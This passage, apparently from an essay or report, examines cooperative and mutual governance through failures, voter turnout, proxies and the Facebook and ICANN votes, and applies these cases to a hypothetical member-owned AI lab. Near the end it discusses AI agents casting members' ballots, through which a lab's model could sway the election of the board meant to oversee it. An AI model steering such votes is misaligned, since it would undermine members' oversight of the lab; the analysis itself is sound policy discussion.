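The law has become stricter too. A building society can now convert only if at least half of its eligible savers vote, three-quarters of those savers agree, and a majority of the borrowers who vote also agree. No building society has converted since 2000. In 2021, a 75% threshold also blocked the sale of LV=, a mutual insurer, to the private equity firm Bain Capital, although about 69% of the members who voted supported it. A 2023 law goes further and lets the government permit cooperatives and mutual insurers to make their reserves permanently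 indivisible.

None of the ten converted societies is still independent. Barclays bought the Woolwich, and the Spanish bank Santander bought Abbey National. Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland, and the combined bank had to be rescued in 2008. Northern Rock suffered a run in September 2007, and the government nationalized it five months later. Bradford & Bingley collapsed in 2008.

A legal difference explains part of this record, which makes it weaker evidence against investor ownership than it seems. Building societies must raise at least half of their funds from members' savings. Northern Rock no longer had to, and by 2007 it relied on the financial markets for most of its money, so it was in trouble as soon as those markets froze.

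Members may not have kept a closer watch on managers than shareholders did. In *The Co-op's mistake was to detach responsibility from power*, the economist John Kay recalls being a director of Halifax before and after it floated. Millions of members re-elected him, but he felt that he really answered to his colleagues and his conscience, and he felt much the same when shareholders elected him.

### The Co-operative Bank

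Britannia, the second-largest building society, stayed mutual but still took large risks. About half of its lending was in areas such as sub-prime mortgages and commercial property, and it borrowed heavily from the financial markets. Kelly (2014), in *Failings in management and governance*, found that this riskier half earned most of the money for the annual bonus that Britannia paid its members. In August 2009 Britannia merged with the smaller Co-operative Bank, and the regulator later said that Britannia would not have survived alone.

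The bank belonged to the Co-operative Group, a consumer cooperative with about 7.6 million members that was best known for its food shops. Before the merger, the bank's advisers made only a cursory check of Britannia's £3.7 billion of corporate loans. The bank allowed £284 million for losses on them, but by June 2013 it had written off £802 million.

A failed attempt to replace the bank's computer systems added almost £300 million to its shortfall. By mid-2013 it had also set aside £269 million to compensate customers to whom it had mis-sold loan insurance. Together with the unexpected losses on Britannia's loans, these costs come to about £1.1 billion.

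Meanwhile, the regulator was requiring all banks to hold more capital, which is a bank's own money that can absorb losses before depositors are hurt. It raised the Co-operative Bank's requirement from £1.9 billion in 2009 to £3.4 billion in January 2013, though the later figure includes an extra buffer. The increase was unusually large, partly because the regulator distrusted the bank's control of risk. As late as December 2011, the bank forecast that it would have £500 million more capital than it needed by June 2013.

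The bank's executives spent much of this time negotiating to buy 632 branches from Lloyds. The talks ended in April 2013. The FCA (2015), one of Britain's financial regulators, reports that the ratings agency Moody's cut the bank's debt rating by six levels on May 9. On June 17 the bank announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital.

An investor-owned bank could have tried to sell new shares, but the Co-operative Bank's only shareholder was the Co-operative Group, a cooperative with little money to spare. Most of the new capital therefore came from bondholders, who exchanged their debt for shares, and the Group's stake fell from 100% to 30%. The Group's members lost control of their bank without voting to convert it, and the Group reported a loss of £2.5 billion for the year.

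### How the Group chose its directors

Members of the Co-operative Group elected its board indirectly. They elected about 500 people to 45 area committees. The committees chose 100 of those people for seven regional boards, and 15 of the 100 for the Group's board. Independent cooperative societies that traded with the Group elected five more directors. A candidate had to serve two years on an area committee and two on a regional board before joining the Group's board, and then had to keep winning re-election at all three levels.

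Lord Myners, a former government minister for financial services, joined the board in December 2013 to review how the Group ran itself. In *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (2014), he calculated that the 15 directors came from a pool of only about 35 eligible people. He told Parliament's Treasury Committee that apart from himself and the five directors from independent societies, nobody on the board had any serious business experience.

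Kelly found that none of the directors who came up through the regions had held a senior job in a bank. They rarely challenged the bank's managers, and when they did, it was usually about cooperative values. In 2010 the bank needed a new chair. One of the four candidates had worked in financial services for more than 40 years, but the selection panel, whose only banking experience was sitting on the bank's board, preferred Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and elected regional representative. The regulator approved him. Colleagues thought he ran meetings well, but in Kelly's view he knew too little about banking to challenge the chief executive. Kelly saw no evidence that having an elected chair made the bank more faithful to cooperative principles.

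The elections were only partly to blame. Kelly holds the executives responsible for the bad decisions, and some of them lacked experience too. The chief executive from 2009 to 2011 came from Britannia and had never worked in a bank. The bank's board also included independent directors who knew the industry, although they were a minority until 2013. Both deputy chairs came to oppose the Lloyds purchase. One resigned over it and the other tried to, but the negotiations continued. In August 2015 the regulator formally censured the bank, which had not been open with its supervisors, according to the Bank of England's *PRA censures Co-operative Bank for serious risk management and transparency failings* (2015).

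The Group had adopted its tiers of elections partly to stop outsiders from demutualizing it. After a merger in 2000, it gave the regional boards extensive powers because cooperators had feared a takeover in the late 1990s. Anyone, whether a carpetbagger or an experienced banker, would have needed years to climb through the committees. Myners thought the tiers did protect the Group, but that their drawbacks were too great. Nationwide's charity rule had much smaller drawbacks, since it didn't affect who could become a director.

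Myners proposed a board of an independent chair, six or seven independent directors with experience similar to that of directors at the Group's competitors, and two executives. All members would vote on the directors each year or so, from candidates approved by a nominations committee. A separate council of about 50 elected members would question the board and guard the cooperative's values. Myners refused to reserve even a couple of board seats for ordinary members, comparing this to making Manchester United field players from Rochdale's football club.

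About 600 elected representatives had to approve any change, and Myners complained that many of them received money or other benefits from the existing system. In May 2014 a general meeting accepted the Group's four broad principles of reform. In August members adopted a compromise that gave independent directors a majority on the board, let members nominate up to three other directors, set the council at 100 seats and gave every member a direct vote. The Group has remained a cooperative. It sold the last of its shares in the bank in 2017. In January 2025, after more than a decade of investor ownership, the bank's new owners, mainly investment funds, sold it to the Coventry Building Society, a mutual.

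### Fagor

Fagor Electrodomésticos, an appliance maker in Spain's Basque Country, was the original member of Mondragon, the world's best-known federation of worker cooperatives. NCEO's *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy* ranks it as Europe's fifth-largest appliance maker. To compete with much larger companies, Fagor borrowed heavily to expand abroad, buying a Polish manufacturer and then, in 2005, the French company Brandt. Then Spain's housing boom ended and few people were fitting new kitchens, while Asian manufacturers were also taking customers. Fagor's sales fell by a third in five years, but it still had to service its debts.

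Mondragon's cooperatives support each other when one gets into trouble, and they had already given Fagor €300 million. In the autumn of 2013, Fagor asked for another €170 million, but the federation's general council refused, saying that the company "no longer responds to market needs." When a court declared Fagor insolvent that November, it had debts of €859 million and €100,000 left in its account, according to GEO (2013), a publication about cooperatives. The failure put 5,642 jobs at risk.

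Fagor's sister cooperatives were more patient than most outside lenders would have been, which gave it several more years to recover but also increased the final cost. They had good reason to stop funding it, because the money came from other workers' enterprises, which might have run short of capital too. The closure made people doubt the whole cooperative model, as *Inter-Cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon* notes, but the federation survived. Its other cooperatives found jobs for many of Fagor's members. Employees in France and Poland had no such protection because they had never been members.

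*Corporate governance as a key aspect in the failure of worker cooperatives* (Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2020) examined how Fagor's structure affected the speed and quality of its decisions. Fagor's members met in a general assembly and elected a governing council to oversee the managers, while a social council represented them as workers. The study found limits to how well these bodies could supervise management. Such a structure puts members of the governing council in an awkward position, because they oversee the same managers they work under.

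Members' interests as workers could also conflict with their interests as owners. In related research, described in the University of the Basque Country's *Human resources policies influenced the failure of Fagor Electrodomésticos*, Basterretxea points to the effects of secure jobs on absenteeism and to the hiring of members' relatives. He acknowledges that family firms and public bodies have these problems too. These problems may have made Fagor less efficient, but they probably did less damage than the debt and the collapse of the Spanish market.

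### GAD

GAD is the closest of these cases to AI infrastructure, because it ran data centers. Local cooperative banks in northwestern Germany founded it in 1963, when few of them could afford their own computer. By 2010 it served about 450 banks, according to LWL, a regional authority in Westphalia. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Promise and Perils of Cooperative Data Centers* describes how GAD grew partly by acquiring other providers. It worked in a business where mistakes are expensive and regulators are strict.

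Merk (2026), in *Cooperative Data Centers*, uses GAD to explain when joint computing works. It has to save members money and let them share risks. Legal or financial advantages help, and so does trust in the cooperative culture around them. GAD's banks also had very similar computing needs, such as accurate accounts and reliable payments, which made it easier for hundreds of them to share one system.

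They still had complaints. At a meeting covered by the newsletter Bank intern (2005), one speaker called the cooperative data centers "quasi-monopolists" and said they should refund customers when their systems went down, as the railways did for late trains. He also criticized the banks, and suggested charging them €200 whenever they asked for a new feature. Owners of a cooperative can evidently feel like captive customers, and they may also ask for too much when the other members share the cost.

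Merk argues that rising costs and a consolidating market can push such cooperatives toward demutualization. GAD was visibly under this pressure by 2005, when a panel concluded that Germany's cooperative banks had room for only one computing provider, as reported in the trade magazine *Genossenschaften für Rheinland und Westfalen* (2005). In July 2015 GAD merged with the other provider, Fiducia, which was already a stock company. In *Innovationsschub für die genossenschaftliche Banken-IT*, Bruns (2015) predicted that the merger would save more than €100 million a year from 2020. Bruns headed the merged company and so had reason to be optimistic, but the company later reported that it had been passing on savings of €125 million a year since October 2020.

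GAD stopped being a cooperative, but outside investors did not take it over. In its 2019 accounts, Fiducia & GAD said that the cooperative banks still owned most of it, largely through regional holding companies with about nine-tenths of the shares. Votes in a German stock company are normally proportional to shares, whereas the law limits how many votes one member of a cooperative can have. The holding companies also stood between a local bank and its computing provider. The banks lost some direct influence but got cheaper computing, which they may well have considered a good trade.

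### The Drivers Cooperative

The Drivers Cooperative was a much younger and smaller business. In 2021 more than 2,500 New York drivers launched it to compete with Uber and Lyft, and about 12,000 eventually signed up. By the summer of 2024, its revenue had fallen by 60% in six months and it was paying drivers late. It had largely given up competing with Uber and was carrying passengers for Access-A-Ride, the city transit authority's service for people with disabilities.

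In *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) reconstructs what happened from 16 interviews, internal documents and months of attending meetings. As the business tried to grow, the drivers' cooperative and the technology platform that its engineers were building separated. The title compares this to the failure of a seal between two parts of an engine. Tortorici attributes the separation to a shortage of capital, political disagreement and a lack of time.

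The platform, Co-op Drive, was an expensive failure. An interviewee in *Un'alternativa al capitalismo digitale?* (Tortorici, 2026), a presentation of the research, calls it "the biggest mistake" and says that the cooperative spent millions on a badly built product. Drivers needed steady work and prompt pay, while engineers needed money and time before they could produce anything drivers could use. The cooperative could not satisfy both groups, though it might have with Uber's resources. It was also hard to make decisions quickly while consulting thousands of members, many of whom needed to learn what a cooperative was.

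Besides this conflict, the cooperative had to contend with thin margins on taxi rides and customers who expect a car within minutes. Tortorici also lists early mistakes over the bylaws and transparency. The cooperative stayed open, and its members elected a new board and launched another platform. Tortorici credits it with helping to win changes in the law.

### How other firms did

These cases are misleading on their own, because many of the cooperatives' competitors failed in the same conditions. Kelly notes that several British banks of similar size also failed or needed support. The government put about £45 billion into the investor-owned Royal Bank of Scotland, far more than the Co-operative Bank needed. Some mutual lenders also failed, such as the Dunfermline Building Society in 2009, but Nationwide survived and took over parts of it. Germany's local cooperative banks survived the crisis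 without a government rescue, while Commerzbank, a large investor-owned rival, needed €18 billion of public money.

Professional directors don't guarantee good oversight either. Kelly praises Tesco, which owned Tesco Bank, for having experienced bankers on its board. Four months after his report, Tesco admitted it had overstated its profits by about £250 million, and it later lost £6.4 billion in a year. Such directors might have saved the Co-operative Bank, but they didn't prevent these problems in Tesco's supermarket business.

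Fagor's factories also failed under investors. A Catalan company bought its Spanish business in 2014, and the business was insolvent again within about five years. An Algerian conglomerate bought Brandt, which lasted longer but went into liquidation in December 2025. In New York, the investor-owned taxi app Juno, which had promised its drivers shares, closed in 2019. The cooperatives' governance may have made things worse, but their industries were also very hard to survive in.

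Studies find that ordinary cooperatives last at least as long as other firms. Quebec's economic development ministry reported in 2008 that 62% of the province's new cooperatives survived for five years, compared with 35% of all new businesses. After ten years the figures were 44% and 20%. The economist Gabriel Burdín found that worker-managed firms in Uruguay between 1997 and 2009 were 29% less likely to close in a given period than conventional ones, after adjusting for differences such as size and industry.

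This evidence has limits. A group that organizes a cooperative may be unusually committed, and Quebec gives cooperatives public support. Most of the firms were also small, and none had to spend billions of dollars before it could sell anything. A farm-supply store with loyal members can survive by cutting costs for a few years, but a frontier lab that did the same would soon have an outdated model.

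Cooperatives that run online platforms seem to have a harder time. Tortorici contacted 245 organizations for a survey and counted 60 failures. Of the 86 that answered, 27 were active, mainly online platform cooperatives, and 14 of these had received no more than $100,000 in investment since they began. They ranked lack of finance as their biggest challenge, lack of customers second and management problems last. The ranking probably understates management problems, because managers may have filled in the survey themselves. Many investor-owned start-ups also fail, so without a comparable count for them, the 60 failures are weak evidence about the cooperative form.

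### The same causes at a frontier lab

A shortage of capital would be the most serious of these problems for a member-owned frontier lab. The Co-operative Bank and Fagor both had enough money in good years but could not raise more in a bad one. A lab with commitments like Anthropic's, many of which it could not cancel, would be in danger if its sales fell even moderately short. Whoever rescued it would probably demand control, as the bank's bondholders did. The members could prepare by selling non-voting shares early and agreeing on emergency terms in advance, such as letting rescuers appoint some directors for three years while members keep the right to buy the rescuers out. Investors might refuse those terms when the time came, so holding a large reserve would be safer than relying on them.

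Members would also have far more to gain by selling a frontier lab than building society members had. If ten million people owned a lab worth $1.5 trillion, like Anthropic, an equal share would be $150,000. Outside investors would supply most of the money, so members would own less of that value, but the investors might still pay for the members' votes. Even a payment of 10% of the lab's value would give each member $15,000. Few people would turn that down to keep a say in a model specification.

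The remedy is unusually easy, though, if the founders adopt it before anyone joins. On joining, every member could agree to give any proceeds of a sale to charity, and the charter could bar members from ever dividing the reserves among themselves. A high voting threshold would also help. These rules would remove most of the temptation to sell, although a later legislature could override them and a court might release members from them if the lab were failing.

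An AI cooperative would find it harder to recruit skilled directors than a bank would. Britain had plenty of retired bankers in 2009, but the Co-operative Group didn't elect them. Few people can judge whether a frontier lab has tested a new model properly, and many of those work for a lab or own shares in one. A cooperative of large firms could recruit experts from its members. A cooperative of individuals couldn't, so it would need to set qualifications for candidates, as Myners proposed, and give the board its own experts and the right to commission outside tests. The committee that decided who was qualified would then have a good deal of power over the election.

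Managers who escape supervision would be more dangerous at a lab than at the Co-operative Bank, but member control might not make this worse. The bank's problems built up for almost four years after the merger before its members learned how bad they were. A lab can train several generations of models in that time, and it has commercial and security reasons to keep its work secret. But investors in Anthropic are in much the same position as the bank's members, because the founders' share outvotes them. A member-elected board that received internal test results directly, rather than through the chief executive, could be better informed than most shareholders are now.

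Conflict between classes of member depends more on a cooperative's design than on its size. GAD's banks were similar enough to share a system for half a century, whereas the Drivers Cooperative had to keep drivers and engineers together and split when money ran short. A lab that shared control between users and researchers would face the same conflict, because users would want low prices and reliable service while researchers would want more computing power for the next model. If the researchers were outvoted, they could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

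## How many members take part, and who wins when few do

In most of the large member-governed institutions that publish counts, fewer than one member in ten votes in ordinary board elections. Turnout has rarely been higher in elections among internet users. Members of British building societies, by contrast, voted in large numbers when conversion would pay them a windfall.

### Electric cooperatives and credit unions

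About 900 electric cooperatives supply power to 42 million Americans, mostly in rural areas. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a research group that favors local ownership, obtained their turnout figures for 2006 to 2011 from the US Department of Agriculture. According to the institute's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016), more than 70% of the cooperatives had turnout below 10%. Kauai's cooperative in Hawaii averaged 31%, among the highest in the country. Small, remote cooperatives often reached 20 to 30%, while those near big cities often fell below 5%.

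Those figures are old, but turnout seems much the same now. Interlochen Public Radio's *The obscure elections behind your rural energy bill* (2026) reports turnouts as low as 10% in Michigan, where one director was running unopposed after more than 42 years on the board. By comparison, off-year city elections often get at least 20%, according to *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* (Smith, 2026).

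Berner and Liang (2025), in *2024 Findings from the Cooperative Governance Research Initiative*, surveyed a wider range of American cooperatives and mutuals. Average turnout was above 80% in worker cooperatives and about 10% in consumer cooperatives. Size probably explains much of the gap, since the median worker cooperative had seven members and the median consumer cooperative had 8,900. Of the cooperatives that elect a board, 55% had not held a contested election in three years. Only 12% of the organizations contacted gave usable answers, and chief executives filled in most of the forms, so the results may make cooperatives look somewhat better than they are.

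Participation is no better at credit unions, which are customer-owned savings and lending institutions. A 2010 study by the Filene Institute, summarized in Credit Union Watch's *Filene* (2015), found that less than 1% of American members attended annual meetings and that most credit unions had exactly as many candidates as vacancies. Turnout may be low even when members vote on giving up their credit union's independence. Filson's *Democracy and Voting in Credit Unions* describes a merger vote at a credit union with $2.1 billion in assets, in which 7,331 of 157,655 members (4.65%) took part.

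Easier voting raises turnout, though from a very low base. At Marine Federal Credit Union in North Carolina, about 500 of 107,000 members used to vote. Gilpatrick's *CU Sees 500% Increase in Member Participation During Board Election* attributes the increase to electronic ballots. It would bring the total to about 3,000 voters, still under 3% of members. When NineStar Connect, an Indiana cooperative, introduced early and online voting, 1,700 of its more than 17,000 members voted, triple the previous record, according to *Grassroots Democracies?*, a history of public and cooperative power.

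High turnout can be misleading too. Citizens' Electric in Missouri regularly recorded turnout above 90%, more than twice the next highest figure in ILSR's data. The likely reason is its rule about proxies, which let one person vote for another. If a member had ever used a proxy ballot and did not return a ballot in a later election, a committee of the board could vote in that member's name.

Proxies decided the 2021 election at Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia, which has more than 170,000 members. Roddy Mitchell won 3,613 members' votes, more than twice as many as the runner-up. The board then gave its 6,049 proxies to the candidate in third place, who took the seat. The board had collected the proxies by mail, with a raffle for prizes such as an iPad, and it treated forms left blank as proxies for itself. *Grassroots Democracies?* reports that the board also swung elections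 in 2016, 2017 and 2019.

### Nationwide's purchase and its contested election

Nationwide, Britain's largest building society, has about 16 million members. In 2024 it bought Virgin Money, a bank, for £2.9 billion without a member vote. The Building Societies Act requires a vote if the price exceeds 15% of the members' equity and the company being bought earns less than half of its income from mortgages, according to Stir to Action's *Make your membership vote count at Nationwide’s AGM in July*. Campaigners said the deal met both tests. City AM's *Nationwide called out over ‘sneaky’ tactics in £2.9bn Virgin Money deal* reports that Nationwide counted Virgin Money's income from swaps, contracts that lenders use to manage interest-rate risk, as mortgage income, which raised the mortgage share above half.

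Nationwide's *An update on our offer to buy Virgin Money* explains that the law required no vote and that Nationwide's own rules left the decision to the board. A Guardian columnist cited by Co-op News said that holding a vote voluntarily might have broken Britain's takeover code. The Sunday Post reported that 500 members could still demand a special meeting if each put down a £50 deposit, and a campaigner circulated an email template for doing so. But the purchase went through that October without a vote.

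The members might well have approved the deal. In a poll of 10,499 of them, 44% were in favor, 48% neutral and 8% opposed. Nationwide commissioned the poll while promoting the deal, and the neutral members did not necessarily agree with it. Still, a poll that size probably represented the membership better than a ballot in which 4% took part.

Around 645,000 members voted at Nationwide's 2024 annual meeting and about 672,000 in 2025, going by the counts in Nationwide (2024) and Nationwide (2025). The 2026 ballot was the first since 2005 to include a candidate nominated by members, James Sherwin-Smith, but the number of voters fell to about 618,000, according to Nationwide's *AGM results* (2026). That is under 4% of all members, or just under 7% of the roughly nine million who were eligible to vote. Turnout at Coventry Building Society, which bought the Co-operative Bank, was 4.93% of eligible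 members in the same year, according to its *AGM results* (2026).

Sherwin-Smith lost by 532,151 votes to 75,939. The board had recommended voting against him because he lacked experience of governing a large organization. He told Norman (2026), in *Nationwide rebel claims mutual offered help for board seat at rival*, that Nationwide's secretary had offered to help him find a directorship elsewhere if he withdrew. Nationwide denied making the offer.

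The form of the ballot also helped the board. A single tick in the "Quick Vote" box at the top cast a member's votes as the board recommended on every question. ShareSoc, a group that represents individual investors, says in *Nationwide's AGM* (2026) that 87% of voters used the box in 2025 and that the law bans such devices in elections for trade union executives. Nationwide refused Sherwin-Smith's request to suspend Quick Vote.

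Nationwide's results do not show how many people used the Quick Vote box in 2026, but the totals allow a rough estimate of how everyone else voted. Every Quick Vote counted against Sherwin-Smith. If 80% of voters ticked the box, they account for about 495,000 of the votes against him, and he would have won among everyone else by about 76,000 to 37,500. He would have won among that group if more than 74% of voters ticked the box, so if the share was anywhere near the previous year's, most of those who voted on him individually wanted him on the board. Many people who ticked the box may have trusted the board's judgment with good reason, so this does not make the result a fraud, but nobody can tell how many of them knew there was a contest.

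### Facebook's user votes

Facebook gave its users a vote in 2009. That February it had changed its terms of service, and users protested that it was claiming permanent rights over their photos and messages. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, withdrew the change and promised users a say over future ones. Under the new system, Facebook would hold a vote if more than 7,000 people commented on a proposed policy change. The result would bind the company only if at least 30% of active users took part.

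| Vote | Question | Votes cast | Result | Votes needed | Share of users voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New governing documents or the old terms | About 666,000 | 74% for the new documents | 60 million | 0.3% |
| June 2012 | A new data use policy or the existing one | 342,632 | 87% for the existing one | 270 million | 0.04% |
| December 2012 | End the voting system, among other changes | 668,872 | 88% against | 300 million | 0.07% |

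In 2009 voters approved Facebook's new documents, and the company adopted them although turnout was far below the threshold. In both 2012 votes it treated the result as advisory and made the changes voters had rejected. The December proposal also let it share data with companies it owned, such as Instagram. Facebook emailed its users about those changes, and about one in 1,500 voted. The company argued that the system encouraged people to post many comments rather than useful ones, because 7,000 comments forced a vote. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, organized tens of thousands of comments in spring 2012.

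A 30% turnout threshold on a free service with a billion users practically guaranteed that management would win. Facebook could have chosen a lower threshold, or kept the existing policy whenever turnout fell short. It also put long legal documents to a single yes-or-no vote, which is a poor way to interest people. The votes are therefore better evidence about Facebook's rules than about how many users would ever take part in governing an online service. Still, simpler questions and better publicity would have had to raise turnout more than 400-fold to make the December 2012 vote binding.

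### ICANN and Wikimedia

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, let the public elect five of its directors in 2000, one for each world region. Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could register. About 158,000 people did, far more than ICANN had planned for, and its computers could not handle the volume. ICANN sent each of them a code by post. About 76,000 used it to activate their membership, and 34,035 voted.

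In Africa 130 people voted, and the winner received just 67 votes. The Asia-Pacific region had 17,745 voters, most of whom chose an executive of the Japanese computer company Fujitsu. Companies and industry groups in Japan had urged people to register, which led to similar appeals elsewhere in Asia. A German news magazine's website had also promoted the election heavily. Observers worried that the election was becoming a contest between countries to sign up the most people. European voters elected Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for a German hackers' club, and North Americans chose Karl Auerbach, an engineer and persistent critic of ICANN.

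ICANN's president argued in 2002 that it could not entrust board seats to a self-selected pool of unknown voters, and the board dropped the elections that year. A nominating committee now chooses many of the directors. Registration had certainly been skewed, but the directors who abolished the elections also removed some colleagues who had been difficult. Auerbach, an elected director, had to sue ICANN to see its corporate records, and in 2002 a California court ordered it to let him inspect them. A director picked by the board would probably not have gone that far, so even a badly flawed election can produce better oversight than appointment.

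The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, still holds elections. To vote, an editor needs at least 300 edits, including 20 in the previous several months. In 2021, 6,873 people voted, about 10% of those eligible, and nearly 6,000 voted in 2024. These are respectable turnouts for volunteers in dozens of countries, but the electorate is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of readers who have no vote.

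The winners control less than a cooperative's directors do. They and the trustees from affiliated groups make up about half of the board. One other seat is for Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, and the board fills the rest itself. The foundation has no members in the legal sense, so voters formally nominate trustees, and the board appoints them and can dismiss them. In December 2015 the board removed James Heilman, a Canadian doctor whom editors had elected that year, and the editors elected him again in 2017. Trustees set the budget and hire the chief executive, but volunteers decide among themselves what each article says.

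Far more people edit Wikipedia than vote for its trustees, perhaps because editors see the effect of a correction at once. Members of an AI cooperative might likewise prefer reporting bad answers to electing directors. A lab might find this division between contributing and voting useful, but reporting bad answers wouldn't give members any control over the budget.

### Why the same people stay in charge

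The sociologist Robert Michels offered the classic explanation for such results in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied Germany's Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged, because a party committed to equality should have been the hardest for a small group to take over. He concluded that every large organization drifts toward rule by a few, a tendency he called the iron law of oligarchy.

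Michels thought this could happen even under good leaders. Thousands of members can't jointly negotiate or keep accounts, so they hire full-time officers. The officers become skilled at the work and control the newspaper, the funds and the agenda. Most members are busy and grateful that someone else is doing the work. After some years the officers depend on their posts for income and status, and come to see a challenge to themselves as a threat to the organization. They bring the most capable critics into the leadership and outlast the rest.

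Two-thirds of the American cooperatives with elected boards in Berner and Liang's survey have a nominating committee. Sitting directors usually serve on these committees, and fewer than 30% of the committees are responsible for finding enough candidates for a contested election. Leaders can also mobilize members when it suits them. An Ohio cooperative collected 2,246 comments from members opposing federal limits on carbon emissions, more than twice the number of people who usually voted in its board elections (Farrell, Grimley and Stumo-Langer, 2016, *Re-Member-ing the Electric Cooperative*).

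The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. Its officers repeatedly lost elections, while those of other unions almost never did. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman attributed this to the union's two permanent parties. Each party had its own candidates, newsletters and supporters, so members heard criticism of the leadership from people who knew the union well, and defeated officers still had a party to return to.

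Several unusual conditions sustained the parties. Printers worked odd hours and spent much of their free time together, in clubs that the union's leaders did not run. Local branches were older than the national union and guarded their independence. Officers earned little more than skilled printers, so an officer who lost an election could return to printing without great hardship. Lipset and his colleagues did not think many organizations could reproduce all these conditions, and regarded the union as an exception to Michels's law rather than a refutation of it.

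Something similar has happened at State Employees' Credit Union in North Carolina, which has more than two million members. Rival slates compete for the board, and a former chief executive, Jim Blaine, writes a blog that often criticizes the management. Three challengers won in 2023. In 2024 the four incumbents won with two-thirds of the vote. About 94,000 people voted, which is only 3 or 4% of the membership, though CUSO Magazine's *Almost 100,000 Members Vote in SECU Election* calls it the largest vote in a credit union board election. Both sides have now won and lost, so directors there have reason to pay attention to voters.

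Users of an AI model have no equivalent of the printers' clubs, but they constantly argue about models on forums that the labs don't control. Parties could form around disagreements, for example between members who want fewer refusals and those who want more caution. A charter could help by giving any group with enough supporters money for a small staff and a way to write to all members without seeing their addresses. The parties' staffs could become small oligarchies, but they would at least compete with each other.

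### A vote among a billion users

Suppose an AI cooperative had a billion eligible users. A 30% quorum would require 300 million votes, more than any country except India has ever counted in a national election. Without a quorum, a turnout of 0.1%, roughly what Facebook got, would mean a million voters. A simple majority of 500,001 people, about one user in 2,000, could then decide for all billion.

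An organized group could win with far fewer. Let N be the number of eligible members, t the turnout among ordinary voters and m the gap between the two sides as a share of their votes. A bloc of B extra voters can reverse the result if

B > N × t × m

If a million ordinary voters split 52% to 48%, the gap is 40,000 votes, and a bloc of 40,001 people can overturn it by voting together for the losing side. With the same split and a 50% turnout in a body of a billion members, the bloc would need just over 20 million people. The bloc can be smaller where ordinary voters have no strong leaning. The British scientist Lionel Penrose worked out in 1946 that if people vote as randomly as tossed coins, the typical gap is about the square root of the number of voters. For a million voters that is 1,000, so a bloc of 2,000 would win about 98% of the time.

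Many groups could find 40,000 members. A game studio's fans might want a model to write more violent scenes, and a government might enroll its civil servants to stop the model from criticizing it. Some blocs would deserve to win. If 40,000 translators joined because a new feature would put them out of work, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give them extra weight for their larger stake. Low turnout also gives them extra weight, but crudely, because it favors any group that is easy to organize, whether or not it has much at stake.

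A quorum guards against small blocs, but it can also reward a proposal's opponents for not voting. Suppose a vote needs 30% turnout, and 20% of members support a proposal while 15% oppose it. If everyone with an opinion votes, turnout is 35% and the proposal passes. If the opponents stay at home, turnout is 20% and the proposal fails, so the members who never intended to vote have in effect sided with the opponents.

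It also matters who benefits when too few people vote. At Facebook, the company benefited. In many electric cooperatives, Smith explains, the sitting directors stay in office if a meeting fails to reach its quorum, so they have little reason to encourage attendance. A low quorum can also suit them, because the votes of a few friends and employees may be enough to win. A lab's charter could instead send the question to a citizens' assembly when turnout is too low, so that managers would gain nothing from low turnout.

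Another option is to require a minimum number of votes in favor rather than a minimum turnout. If a proposal needed a majority and the support of 1% of all members, ten million people would have to vote for it, and opponents could not defeat it by staying away. A bloc of 40,000 could not change anything on its own, but proposals with much wider support might fail too, since ten million is about 15 times the number of people who voted in Facebook's largest ballot. Neither kind of threshold works well for board elections, where somebody has to win.

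### Fake accounts and AI agents

When so few real people vote, fake accounts could easily decide the result. In the summer of 2012 Facebook estimated that 1.5% of its accounts, or about 14 million, were fakes set up for purposes such as spam. That was roughly 20 times the number of votes cast that December. Nobody seems to have used them to sway the vote, but there was little reason to, since the company could ignore the outcome. A binding vote at a frontier lab would be a much more attractive target. If each convincing account cost $1, a majority in the example above would cost about $500,000, which a rival company or an intelligence service could easily afford.

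Fake participation has already happened on a large scale. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments on a 2017 plan to repeal American net neutrality rules were fake. Campaigns funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million of them, many using real people's names without permission. A college student who opposed the repeal had used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names. Checking that each name belonged to a real person would have caught the student's comments but not those submitted under real people's names.

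AI agents make such fraud easier because they can operate accounts and hold conversations by themselves. They can also undermine defenses based on activity, such as Wikimedia's requirement of 300 edits. That requirement roughly tested commitment because the edits took a person many hours, but an agent could make them quickly. An AI cooperative would probably have to check passports, require voters to appear in person or use some biometric test. Each of these would exclude people. Hundreds of millions have no official identity document, and many others would not want an AI company to hold a record linking their identity to their conversations. An outside agency could check members' identities and tell the cooperative only that each member was a distinct person.

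Agents acting for real members pose a different problem. A busy member might reasonably ask an assistant to read the candidates' statements and fill in the ballot. If ten million members did so and a million voted for themselves, the assistants would cast more than 90% of the votes. Turnout would look much healthier, as it did at Citizens' Electric, but the result would depend heavily on how the assistants chose when members gave no instructions. If most of them ran on the cooperative's own model, the people who trained it could influence the election of the board meant to supervise them. This would resemble Nationwide's Quick Vote, except that the recommendation would come in a private conversation that nobody else could read.

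A ban on agents would be hard to enforce, and agents could help by explaining long proposals to members who would otherwise ignore them. A sensible rule might let an assistant inform a member but require the member to confirm each choice separately. An agent with no instruction on a question would have to abstain. For contested elections, the cooperative could also let outsiders test how its model described the candidates. Some members would still confirm whatever the assistant suggested, much as many now tick the box at the top of the form.

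### Whether low turnout means members are content

Low turnout is defensible. Members have little reason to spend an evening studying candidates if their bills are fair and their own vote will almost certainly not change the result. They may be relying on others to warn them of problems. A board that knows members could remove it might behave well even if they never do, so the power to vote could be valuable even when few members use it.

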